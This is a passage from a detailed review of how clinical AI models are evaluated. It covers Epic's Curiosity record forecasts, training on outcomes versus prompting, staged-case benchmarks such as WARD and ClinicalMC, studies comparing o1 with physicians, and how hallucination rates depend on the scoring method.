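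*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer 4.3-billion-parameter model that can read twice as much of a patient's history. The study also added children's records, blood pressure, weight, drug doses and deaths. The table shows the results for adults, and the 2025 columns are for the earlier billion-parameter model.

| Visit and type of event | Past events, 2025 | Model, 2025 | Past events, 2026 | Model, 2026 |
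|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: diagnoses | 0.098 | 0.548 | 0.330 | 0.545 |
| Office: laboratory tests | 0.129 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.521 |
| Office: drugs | 0.075 | 0.251 | 0.265 | 0.320 |
| Office: procedures | 0.127 | 0.638 | 0.319 | 0.640 |
| Emergency: diagnoses | 0.106 | 0.450 | 0.244 | 0.443 |
| Emergency: laboratory tests | 0.415 | 0.840 | 0.495 | 0.837 |
| Emergency: drugs | 0.170 | 0.536 | 0.262 | 0.552 |
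| Emergency: procedures | 0.158 | 0.600 | 0.272 | 0.617 |
| Admission: diagnoses | 0.171 | 0.469 | 0.301 | 0.473 |
| Admission: laboratory tests | 0.595 | 0.899 | 0.617 | 0.919 |
| Admission: drugs | 0.320 | 0.616 | 0.367 | 0.635 |
| Admission: procedures | 0.237 | 0.619 | 0.326 | 0.657 |

The models predicted better than the patients' past events in every row, but the 2025 figures overstate the difference. For drugs ordered at office visits, the 2025 model scored more than three times as high as past events. In the 2026 paper, past events scored 0.265 and the newer, larger model scored only 0.320. Nagarathnam and colleagues used the best of eight look-back periods, from one month to the whole history, and separated drugs that doctors ordered from drugs that patients reported taking. Neither paper explains why past events scored so much higher in 2026.

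The 2026 model's lead is more convincing for emergency visits, where its scores for drugs and procedures are more than double those of predictions based on past events. People usually go to an emergency department with a new problem, so their old prescriptions don't help much in predicting what the doctor will do. The model must have learned something about how doctors respond to a complaint.

#### What counts as an order

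The record lists each component of a blood panel separately, and one common panel has eight components, so a single correct guess can count eight times towards the score of 0.919 for laboratory tests. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model predicted 92% of doctors' decisions about tests. Many tests are also routine for anyone admitted to hospital, which is why predictions based on past events alone scored 0.617.

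The procedures are also a mixed group, including scans, operations and billing codes for the complexity of the visit. A model can score well on office procedures partly by predicting those codes. Neither paper gives a separate score for scans, so the results can't show how well Curiosity would predict the choice between CT and ultrasound for the man with suspected appendicitis.

Larger models did better at first. For drugs prescribed at office visits, the score rose from 0.176 with 62 million parameters to 0.251 with a billion. Moving to 4.3 billion parameters and richer data improved predictions of drugs and tests at office visits but made almost no difference for diagnoses or tests at emergency visits. These predictions may already be nearly as accurate as differences between doctors allow, or the model may need notes missing from its data. No clinician attempted the same task, so there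 is no human score to help decide between these explanations.

Neither Epic paper used a text-trained model as a baseline. Waxler and colleagues compared Curiosity with regression, decision trees and neural networks trained on the same records, but in the single-visit test the only baseline was the patient's past events. The results show that records contain a great deal of information about what doctors will do, but not how much of it a text-trained model already has. A researcher could test this by writing out the same history and header in words and asking a chatbot for a list of likely orders.

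### Training on outcomes compared with prompting alone

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses the same hospital notes to test a language model before and after training on records, and to test GPT-5, a stronger general model without that training.

The notes came from 702 admissions in MIMIC-III, an older research database of intensive-care patients from one hospital. For each admission, the team picked a random moment before discharge. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the notes up to that moment and wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would receive a blood transfusion, go on dialysis or die during the stay. In a separate step, Gemini read the later notes and labelled each question yes or no. The team dropped questions that the notes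 could not settle, then kept 500 of the remaining 6,900 for testing and used the rest for training.

The team trained gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. For each training question, the model wrote out its reasoning and a probability four times. Each answer was scored on the logarithm of the probability it had given to what actually happened, so a confident wrong answer scored very low. Training then favoured the higher-scoring answers. The team left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters.

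The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The last column below is calculated from the paper's published figures, which imply that the answer to 137 of the 500 test questions was yes.

| | Brier score | Average calibration error | AUROC | Events among the 50 highest-risk predictions |
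|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess (24.8%) every time | 0.1996 | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted only | 0.1994 | 12.7 points | 0.699 | 32 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.1457 | 4.2 points | 0.795 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained on outcomes | 0.1453 | 4.0 points | 0.799 | 42 |

By Brier score, the untrained gpt-oss-120b did no better than always predicting 24.8% without using the notes. It extracted some useful information about the patients, since its AUROC of 0.699 was well above chance, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that they cancelled out the benefit of its ranking. Training corrected most of the miscalibration and also raised the AUROC by 0.10, so the model had learned more than how often such events occur.

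This supports the idea that gpt-oss-120b had not learned something from text alone that it could learn from records. The prompt contained the same notes before and after training, so the improvement can't have come from extra patient information in the prompt.

GPT-5 matched the trained model without any of the 6,400 training questions, which limits how far that idea extends. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0004, and among the 50 highest-risk predictions the two models differ by one event. Turtel and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Their 500 test questions probably come from only about 50 admissions, with an average of almost ten questions each, so we can't tell from such a small gap which model is better.

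GPT-5 may have learned enough from general training to make good forecasts from a patient's notes. It may also have been trained on these patients' records. OpenAI does not disclose the training data of either model, and Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that both may have learned from MIMIC-III or from work based on it. In that case, GPT-5 would not be a purely text-trained model for this test.

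gpt-oss-120b may have learned Gemini's tendencies as well as facts about patients, because Gemini generated the questions and answers for both the training and test sets. If Gemini tended to ask about treatments that doctors were unlikely to start, or to answer "no" when notes were vague, a model could learn those patterns from thousands of examples. Turtel and colleagues list errors in the questions, labels and timing as possible problems, and suggest more rigorous checks in future work. They also report choosing the final version of the model by its performance on validation questions, but describe only a training set and a test set.

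The questions cover clinicians' actions, such as starting a drug, as well as deaths and bacterial culture results. The paper gives one score for all of them, so it doesn't show whether training helped more with actions or with outcomes. All three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and trained the model with the company's software, so they had an interest in showing that the method works. That makes the less flattering part of their results, the near-tie with GPT-5, easier to believe.

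On this evidence, training on records can make a weak model predict well, but a stronger general model may predict well without it. The results for the two versions of gpt-oss-120b fit the theory's prediction that training on records helps, but GPT-5's result does not. A better test would use recent records that no developer could have trained on, include only questions about orders, and take its labels from the ordering system instead of from another language model.

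### Orders as a sign of what clinicians suspect

Some of the success of models trained on health records may come from inferring what clinicians think from their orders. If a doctor has asked for a surgical review of a man with abdominal pain and told him not to eat, anyone who sees those orders can guess that he will be admitted. They don't need to know anything about appendicitis, because the doctor has already done the medical reasoning.

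The effect can be large. Researchers used 305,732 admissions in the MIMIC-IV database to train some models on patients' test results and vital signs, and others on the pattern of test ordering without the results.

| Outcome (AUROC) | Results and vital signs | Ordering patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
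| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

The tests that clinicians ordered predicted death and sepsis almost as well as the test results did. Adding the ordering patterns to the results improved the predictions very little, which suggests that the two contain much the same information about how ill a patient is. The ordering patterns were about as informative for night admissions as for daytime ones, so they probably reflect more than staffing.

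Drug orders can carry a similar signal. *Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning* reports that the number of medicines ordered for a patient over the previous year predicted death from any recorded cause better than the number of diagnoses did. The number of medicines can predict death without the drugs causing it, because doctors prescribe more drugs to sicker patients, including those who are sicker in ways that a list of diagnoses misses.

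Waxler and colleagues tested whether Curiosity could anticipate diagnoses of 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts and joints or connective tissue. They made forecasts at several points in the year before each patient's diagnosis. For most of the diseases, the largest model had given more than half the patients at least a 10% risk by the last forecast. The team say they can't tell whether the model detected the disease before the doctors did, or detected that the doctors had begun to investigate it.

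How much it matters that a model relies on doctors' orders depends on how the model is used. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) lists hospital operations and differential diagnosis among the possible uses. A bed manager can use the orders to predict how many patients will stay overnight without needing to know why they are predictive. A doctor who wants a second opinion gains much less from a model that has inferred the doctor's own suspicion from the tests already ordered.

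Orders also complicate comparisons between record-trained and text-trained models. In the San Francisco emergency study, GPT-4-turbo received only the history and examination from the first note. A record-trained model that also received the orders placed in the first hour would have an advantage, even if it had learned no more about local practice. In a fair comparison, both models would receive the same orders, up to the same minute.

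### When a simulated frequency is a probability

Curiosity forecasts an event by counting how often it occurs in simulations, and these counts need to be checked against real outcomes before anyone treats them as risks. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of a model that simulates 100 futures for a patient, 60 of which include a readmission. The resulting 60% risk is only the frequency in the simulations. If 45% of real patients with that forecast were readmitted, a hospital relying on the 60% figure would plan for too many readmissions and might overtreat people at low risk. "Zero-shot" means that the model has not been trained for the specific forecast, so its counts have not yet been adjusted to match how often that outcome occurs.

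Forecasts based on few simulations are also coarse. With 20 simulated visits, a predicted probability can only be a multiple of 5%. An event with a true probability of 1% will be absent from all 20 about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the forecast will then be zero. Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of simulations and started to level off at around 64, with the largest gains for rare diseases.

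Unfinished simulations can also distort the counts. Each simulation has a limited number of tokens, and some run out before the forecast period ends. The program discards these unless the event has already happened. If the event happens in 10 of 100 simulations, 60 reach the end without it and 30 run out of tokens first, the forecast is 10 out of 70, or 14%. Had all 100 finished, it could have been anywhere from 10% to 40%. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that simulations are especially likely to go unfinished for patients with many recorded events, who are often the sickest.

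The 2025 model was fairly well calibrated for some forecasts. Its predictions of how many times a patient would be admitted in the next year were off by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average, and its predictions of office visits by about 4 to 5 points. A model that is well calibrated across a national database can still be poorly calibrated in one hospital, or for one group of patients within it. At a hospital that admits fewer people than average, the forecasts of admission would be too high, even if the model ranked the patients perfectly by risk.

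Stanford HAI recommends that developers report calibration, separate results for rare and common events, and how often simulations fail to finish. It also recommends testing the models on quite different populations and checking whether forecasts depend on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. Nigam Shah co-wrote both these recommendations and *Curiosity-0826-4B*, which compares predicted with actual death rates but leaves local calibration, simulation completion rates and performance in new settings largely to future work. The paper states that its results do not by themselves establish that the simulated estimates are calibrated risks for individuals.

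Even a perfectly calibrated simulation describes the care that patients would receive if doctors carried on as before. Waxler and colleagues hope that later versions will answer questions such as what would happen if a patient started metformin, a diabetes drug, today. Adding a metformin token to the record and running the simulation would not answer this because doctors choose which patients get the drug, as they do with statins. Practice also changes after the records end, which for both versions of Curiosity was in April 2025. If surgeons have since begun to treat more cases of uncomplicated appendicitis with antibiotics, the simulated patients will keep having operations at the old rate until Epic retrains the model.

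## Staged cases and simulated hospitals: choosing the next step as information arrives

In the record reviews and prediction studies, the model received a file that someone else had put together, whereas a doctor has to build that file. When the man with abdominal pain arrives, the emergency doctor knows little beyond his complaint and must decide what to ask, what to test, and when to stop looking and act. Researchers imitate this with staged cases, releasing a patient's information in steps and asking the model what to do at each one. Some also build a simulated hospital, where the model must request every examination and a computer program returns the result if the patient's real record contains one.

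### Abdominal pain with the results hidden

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from the records of 2,400 patients in MIMIC-IV. All had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The model at first received only the history of the illness. It then requested a physical examination, blood tests or scans until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

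The database's rules barred the team from sending records to companies such as OpenAI, so they used models they could download, all based on Meta's Llama 2. They tested three of these on the full task. When the models received every result at the start, their average accuracy across the four conditions was between 58.8% and 67.8%. When they had to request the results, it fell to between 45.5% and 54.9%. On a sample of 80 patients, with every result supplied, German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. No doctor attempted the version in which they had to request results, so we don't know how much their accuracy would have fallen.

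The models tended to diagnose too early. Guidelines for all four conditions recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but one model, WizardLM, requested it for only 63.9% of patients. Treatment plans were also incomplete. When the models correctly diagnosed appendicitis, they recommended an operation for about 97% of the patients who had one, but antibiotics for only 6% to 26% of those who needed them. A plan that listed only "appendectomy" did not necessarily rule out antibiotics, but a team that followed it exactly would not have given any.

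More information sometimes made the diagnosis worse. Llama 2 Chat recognised inflamed gallbladders 18.5 percentage points more often from the history and scan reports alone than from the complete file. Similarly, most models in the Berlin heart-valve study did better with a short summary than with the original reports. Changing the order of the same information also changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points.

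These models were weak by current standards. WizardLM recognised only 24.1% of high blood test results as high, even with the normal range printed beside them. The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later teams have used similar designs to test much stronger models.

### WARD: 240 decisions in 40 patients' care

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on WARD, which follows 40 patients through 95 hospital stays. Clinicians chose the patients from one institution's records because their care involved many consequential decisions, and 35 of the 40 had cancer. The team marked 240 points when something important changed, such as the arrival of a biopsy result. At each point, the model saw everything available by then and nothing later. It had to fill in a long form covering the relevant evidence,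 the patient's current state, the next actions, and whether to investigate further, continue treatment, wait for a result or discharge the patient.

GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and a panel of 20 physicians checked each one against the record, with the option to accept, revise or reject each item. The draft and the final version both contained 823 actions. Ding and colleagues point out that the physicians may have changed the wording without changing the number, but don't report how often this happened. The number of actions listed for each situation may therefore still reflect GPT-4o's draft.

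Of the fifteen models tested, three medical models never produced a form that the scoring program could read. Three physicians completed the same form for 50 of the decision points. The table gives F1 scores. The median for linking evidence is calculated from the individual models' published scores.

| | Median of 12 models, all 240 points | Mean of nine models, 50 points | Mean of three physicians, same 50 points |
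|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant evidence | 48.42% | | |
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 11.45% | 11.85% | 21.55% |
| Describing the patient's state | 17.72% | 14.70% | 28.15% |
| Choosing the next actions | 11.81% | 15.79% | 35.01% |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the drop from 48.42% for finding evidence to 11.81% for choosing actions, but part of it comes from the scoring. A model only has to pick the right entries from a numbered list to score on evidence, whereas to score on an action it has to write a sentence that another language model judges to have the full meaning of the reference answer. One of the judge's training examples has the reference "continue chemotherapy after reviewing" the blood count, kidney function, liver function and symptoms. An answer that mentions only the blood count earns nothing and counts against the F1 score twice, as a wrong action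 and as a missed one.

The physicians scored 35.01%, which shows how strict this measure is. Their score for finding evidence was not published, so we can't tell whether they would also have scored lower on acting on evidence than on finding it.

The physicians' lead over the models is better evidence, because both groups worked from the same records and were scored the same way. The physicians led by 19.22 percentage points on next actions, with a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 24. The best models were closer to the physicians than this average suggests. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 24.96% across all 240 points, while the three physicians scored between 27.40% and 43.21% on their 50 points. That range also shows that the physicians often chose different actions from one another.

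All 12 models were more accurate when the right decision was to keep investigating than when it was to continue treatment. GPT-5.6 SOL, for example, was right 90.0% of the time in the first situation and 41.5% in the second. This would fit the tendency towards extra tests in the German tumour board study.

#### Evidence that a model finds but does not use

Ding and colleagues' answer key links each piece of evidence to the conclusions and critical actions that depend on it. They also measured what they call linked-evidence nonresponse, the share of these conclusions and actions that a model misses or contradicts after correctly identifying the evidence.

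Suppose that the man with abdominal pain has had his ultrasound, which shows a swollen appendix, and that the model lists the scan as key evidence. In this invented example, the answer key links the scan to four items:

| Linked item | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis is the likely diagnosis | "Probable acute appendicitis" | Matched |
| The scan is no longer pending | "Awaiting ultrasound" | Contradicted |
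| Ask a surgeon to see him now | Nothing | Missed |
| Start antibiotics and stop food | "Start antibiotics" | Missed, because it is only partly right |

The nonresponse rate is three out of four, or 75%. If the model had overlooked the scan, none of these items would count towards the rate, and the model's evidence score would fall instead.

The 12 models' rates ranged from 74.47% to 90.90%. These rates include partly correct answers, like the one about antibiotics, so they overstate how much of what the evidence implied the models ignored. There is no published rate for physicians to compare them with.

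Some of the failures were nevertheless plain contradictions. A 48-year-old woman's record contained two laboratory reports on cell samples, one of which showed thyroid cancer. Qwen3-14B, a small model, summarised both reports correctly but then listed them as pending. It also advised settling the diagnosis before surgery, although the record showed that she had already had the operation.

#### Acting in the simulated hospital

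Ding and colleagues built a simulated hospital for ten of the patients, nine with breast conditions and one with a thyroid condition. The model could question the patient, read records, order tests, perform procedures, start treatments and arrange discharge, one action at a time. In most cases it could take up to 40 actions. The simulator moved the case forward only when an action matched a step in the patient's real care and all the steps required before it were complete.

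Four models took a total of 1,204 actions, and 11.46% moved care forward. Another 27.66% came too early because an earlier step was missing. The largest group, 52.66%, were valid requests for which the record had no result to release.

Some of those valid requests were useful. GPT-5.6 SOL treated a 69-year-old woman with a breast lump. It first tried to take a biopsy too soon, then went back for the consent records and an ultrasound, and obtained the biopsy that showed cancer. Next it ordered tests for hormone receptors and HER2, a protein that some breast cancers overproduce. Doctors routinely order these tests to guide treatment, but the simulator had no results for them. The model then repeated the same order. None of its last 31 actions moved the case forward, and in one of them it requested the report of a cancer operation that had not taken place.

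Clinicians reviewed five failed runs to see how often the simulator had not credited sensible actions. They judged 24 of 168 actions (14%) reasonable, so the simulator's limits explain some, but not most, of the low score in those runs. The overall score of 11.46% is also less poor than it looks, because a model that completed all 141 steps in the ten cases would still score only 37% if it used its full allowance of 380 actions.

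The number of completed cases is easier to interpret. A scripted run that followed the real care completed all ten cases within the action limit, while the models completed one case in 40 attempts. Raising the limit to 60 actions made no difference. Technical faults account for some failures. Nine of Gemini 3.6 Flash's ten runs ended because it repeatedly sent commands in the wrong format, and four of Kimi K3's runs stopped because of transmission problems.

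Two senior clinicians who didn't know which model they were judging rated each run from 1 to 7. GPT-5.6 SOL averaged 4.4, where 4 means mixed but adequate care, and the other three averaged between 2.3 and 3.1. GPT-5.6 Terra was the best of the four at naming next actions on the form but averaged only 2.8. Evidently a model can be good at naming sensible actions without being good at keeping track of what has already happened. In one case, Terra operated for breast cancer before reading the biopsy report, then wrote that the operation had followed confirmation of cancer.

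### Treatment plans in ClinicalMC

Most of WARD's patients had cancer. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered many more departments, using 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 English case reports. It divided each patient's stay into stages, from choosing a department on arrival to the final diagnosis. In the main experiment, the model received the correct answers to earlier stages before attempting the next, so a wrong diagnosis could not spoil its treatment plan.

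The treatment plans still had little in common with what the patients received. Across all models, the average overlap for the first treatment plan ranged from 1.42% to 13.20% on the English cases and from 1.47% to 7.84% on the Chinese ones. The table shows results for four of the models on the English cases.

| | Preliminary diagnosis (F1) | First treatment plan (overlap) | Final diagnosis (F1) |
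|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.73% | 11.62% | 93.13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 31.86% | 13.20% | 58.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 27.69% | 10.95% | 69.62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.51% | 10.87% | 82.19% |
| Medical student, on a sample | 88.75% | 83.06% | 90.95% |

The overlap measure, intersection over union, is the number of treatments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the record lists four treatments and the model lists eight, with three in common, the overlap is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%, and F1 is 50%. In a single case, the top score of 13.20% would correspond to an F1 of about 23%, close to the best model's score for next actions in WARD.

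The choice of measure therefore explains part of the difference between treatment and final diagnosis, but a gap remains after converting the scores. Another reason for the gap is that the final diagnosis came at the end of the stay, when the model could read the clinicians' assessments and see which treatments they had given, so the task was in large part reading. The preliminary diagnosis is a better comparison, and no model in the table reached 35% on it.

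One medical student's scores on 100 cases are hard to accept as a human standard. The student matched 83% of the combined treatment lists, although experienced doctors often disagree about treatment. In WARD, three physicians averaged an F1 of 35% on next actions. The student's result may reflect the sample or the marking more than what clinicians can do.

The English cases also came from published reports. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, which may have been treated in ways few doctors would try first. Hou and colleagues also removed patients who died or did not improve, so the reference treatments were those that preceded a recovery. But the models may have seen the reports in training, which would have helped them. To check for this, the team included Asclepius, a model trained on the same collection. It did very badly, choosing the right department in only 0.02% of cases, when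 guessing among 24 departments would be right about 4% of the time. It was probably failing to answer in a usable form, so its scores are weak evidence about whether having seen the reports helps.

Most of the models were small or inexpensive. The team tested some large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are a poor guide to what those models could do.

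### A model that outperformed physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It tested two related OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1, in six experiments, most of which included scores from physicians.

In one experiment, o1-preview read difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listed possible diagnoses and said which tests it would order next. Two physicians compared its testing plan with what the patients' doctors had done. They judged the plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. The model's diagnoses were about as accurate for cases published after its training text ended as for earlier ones, which suggested to the researchers that it had not simply memorised the cases.

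Another experiment used five cases in which the model answered a series of questions about how to manage the patient. The marking scheme came from an earlier study, and 25 physicians had helped develop it. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians who could use ordinary reference sources. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model scored 48 percentage points higher than those physicians (confidence interval 38 to 59).

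The lead is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from only five cases. The physicians' answers also came from the earlier study, so the people who marked the model's answers may have been more generous than the original markers. Marking schemes of this kind give points for each relevant item, which may favour a model that writes at length over a doctor who writes only the decision.

The most realistic experiment used 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each case, the model o1 and two attending physicians read the same text from the health record and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists blind and could rarely tell who had written each one.

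| Correct or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. That counts against the idea that language models do well only after someone else has gathered the facts. The notes were also unedited, unlike the cleaned-up cases in most tests.

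But the experiment scored diagnoses, not actions. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, more than they need to name the disease. A doctor may be able to decide that the man needs a scan without knowing whether he has appendicitis or an inflamed bowel. The physicians also worked from text alone, so the study doesn't show how o1 would compare with a doctor at the bedside.

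The model did not clearly outperform physicians on every test. In one set of teaching cases, it included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians included. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead over physicians could have been due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman ability based on much the same experiments. The *Science* version dropped "superhuman" from its title.

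### Why studies of the same model disagree

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks before the *Science* paper, reached a much less favourable verdict. It tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases revealed the history, examination and test results in stages, with questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and management. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The paper reports only that the failure rate for these lists often exceeded 80%.

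Both studies tested OpenAI's o1, so the choice of model can't explain their different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. In the Boston emergency study, a list of possible diagnoses scored well if it included the right one or something very close. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options and failed any answer that missed a correct option or included a wrong one.

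For the man with abdominal pain, a model might suggest appendicitis, a kidney stone and a bowel infection. If he turned out to have appendicitis, the list would succeed under the Boston rule, but it would fail under the rule for the teaching cases if the answer key also included Crohn's disease.

All-or-nothing marking can turn fairly good answers into a very high failure rate. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right on only about 20% of such questions (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20) and fail the other 80%. Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 90% across the models with all question types combined. In their regression, questions about possible diagnoses scored 8 percentage points lower than questions about tests, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rate suggests.

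The table compares the main tests on what the model had to do, what it knew and what earned credit.

| Test | Model's task | Information | What earned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, next actions | Write every appropriate action | The record up to that point | A complete match in meaning, with a penalty for extra actions |
| ClinicalMC, first treatment | Write a treatment plan | First findings and the correct diagnosis | Overlap with the recorded treatments |
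| Brodeur and colleagues, next test | Propose tests | A published case | Physicians' judgment of the plan against the real one |
| Brodeur and colleagues, management | Answer questions about a case | A written case | Points from an expert marking scheme |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | List possible diagnoses | Unedited notes | A list with the right or a very close diagnosis |
| Rao and colleagues, possible diagnoses | Select all that apply | The opening stage of a teaching case | Every correct option and no wrong ones |

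Only some of these tests compared the model with physicians. Rao and colleagues tested no physicians, so their results can't show whether doctors would have failed the same questions. They also left optional reasoning modes switched off, which probably made some models perform worse. Physicians did better than the models in WARD and worse in most of the *Science* experiments, but the two groups of physicians faced different tasks.

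Models sometimes did better on management than on diagnosis, and their diagnostic performance varied with the stage of the case. In the teaching cases, they scored about 5 points higher on management questions than on questions about tests, and the gap was larger for questions about possible diagnoses. o1-preview's best result against physicians was also on management. In ClinicalMC, the same models that did well on the final diagnosis did badly on the preliminary one.

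How open the question is seems to matter at least as much. In the teaching cases, the model received the earlier facts and then answered a management question with a fixed set of options. At a decision point in WARD, the model had to work out which problems were still unsolved and write everything that should happen next. The second task is closer to a doctor's work, and models have done worse at it than physicians have. To find out how much of that gap is real, researchers could give current models and physicians the same open questions and have other physicians mark the answers blind, with partial credit. The *Science* team did something close to this for diagnoses in the emergency department, but none of these studies did it for actions.

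### Knowing a guideline and applying it

A model can choose the wrong next step because it lacks knowledge of the relevant guideline or fails to apply it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) introduces CPGBench, a set of conversations designed to test for each failure separately. Its developers collected 3,418 public guidelines from nine countries or regions and 24 specialties, and extracted 32,155 recommendations from them. For each recommendation, they generated a multi-turn conversation where it applies.

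The detection task tests whether the model can recognise and recall the relevant guideline content, and the adherence task tests whether its advice follows the recommendation. A model could recall that emergency surgeons recommend ultrasound first for suspected appendicitis and still suggest a CT when a worried patient describes the pain over several messages. This failure would need a different remedy from a gap in knowledge, because looking up the guideline would only supply content the model could already recall.

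The range of countries and specialties makes the test broader than earlier ones, but it also brings in conflicting advice, such as on which scan to do first for suspected appendicitis. The developers treat guidelines as the standard models should meet, so a high score would show only that a model follows the recommendation behind each conversation.

### Asking the same question again

Most of these tests use one answer, or the average of a few. A clinician who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees only one answer, and asking again might have produced the opposite advice. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four short cases from hospital medicine. Each required a choice between two options, such as whether to transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin. The team put every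 case to six models in five separate sessions.

The models often disagreed with one another, as the researchers would have expected of six doctors. The researchers were more surprised that a model often changed its recommendation when given an identical prompt. OpenEvidence, the only specialist medical tool in the test, was the most consistent, according to their account of the study for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

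Five sessions can reveal even moderate instability, though they can't measure it precisely. A model that recommends transfusion 80% of the time will give the same answer in all five sessions only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). Four cases chosen for their difficulty also provide little evidence about routine decisions. Chandak and co-authors found much steadier answers in their study of ethical dilemmas, but their models were mostly newer and their cases were different, and either could explain the contrast.

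Inconsistent answers matter more in a staged case than in a single question. If a model recommends a transfusion in one run of a case and observation in another, the simulated patient's blood results will differ the next day, and every later decision will start from different facts. Ding and colleagues ran each model only once per case in their simulated hospital, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. They reduced this variation by setting the models to favour their most probable wording.

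The Pennsylvania researchers advise clinicians who already use these tools to repeat a question or ask more than one model. Differing answers show that the recommendation is unstable, but agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

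## Question-answering tests: how often medical answers contain hallucinations

In question-answering tests, researchers ask a model medical questions and check whether its statements are true, whereas staged cases test whether it chooses the right action. Published hallucination rates from question-answering tests range from about 3% to more than 80%, and differences between models explain only part of that range. The rate also depends on how researchers define a hallucination, whether the questions are ordinary or misleading, whether researchers count claims or whole answers, and who judges the answers.

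### One answer, three hallucination rates

Suppose the man with suspected appendicitis asks a chatbot about his illness and gets an answer that makes ten claims:

1. Appendicitis is inflammation of the appendix.
2. The pain often starts around the navel.
3. It often moves to the lower right of the abdomen.
4. Many patients lose their appetite.
5. A raised white-cell count makes appendicitis more likely.
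6. A normal white-cell count rules it out.
7. CT can show an inflamed appendix.
8. Ultrasound can also show one.
9. Surgeons usually remove the appendix by keyhole surgery.
10. Antibiotics alone can treat some uncomplicated cases.

Claim 6 is false, because some people with appendicitis have a normal count. Researchers would report a hallucination rate of 10% if they divided false claims by all claims, and 100% if they measured the share of answers with at least one false claim. An examiner who asked only how surgeons treat appendicitis, and marked only that part of the answer, would report 0%.

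Counting the share of answers that contain a falsehood also penalises long answers. If every claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 10% of ten-claim answers will contain a falsehood, compared with about 40% of fifty-claim answers. Researchers who count omissions as hallucinations would find a second one in the answer about appendicitis, because it doesn't mention that the condition can come back after antibiotics.

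Medical experts who apply the same definition to the same text can disagree about what is wrong with it. Kim and colleagues had seven annotators, all with medical degrees or equivalent expertise, mark hallucinations in five models' answers about 20 published case reports. For one report, GPT-4o wrote a timeline of the patient's illness. One annotator faulted it for leaving out a gastric bypass six years earlier. Another objected to the timing of two doctor's visits but considered the content accurate, and a third said that findings from the clinic and the emergency department were in the wrong places.

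The overlap between two annotators' labels averaged 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for how risky it was, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Kim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but it is low enough that a different panel could have produced quite different rates from the same answers.

### Ordinary questions and exam questions

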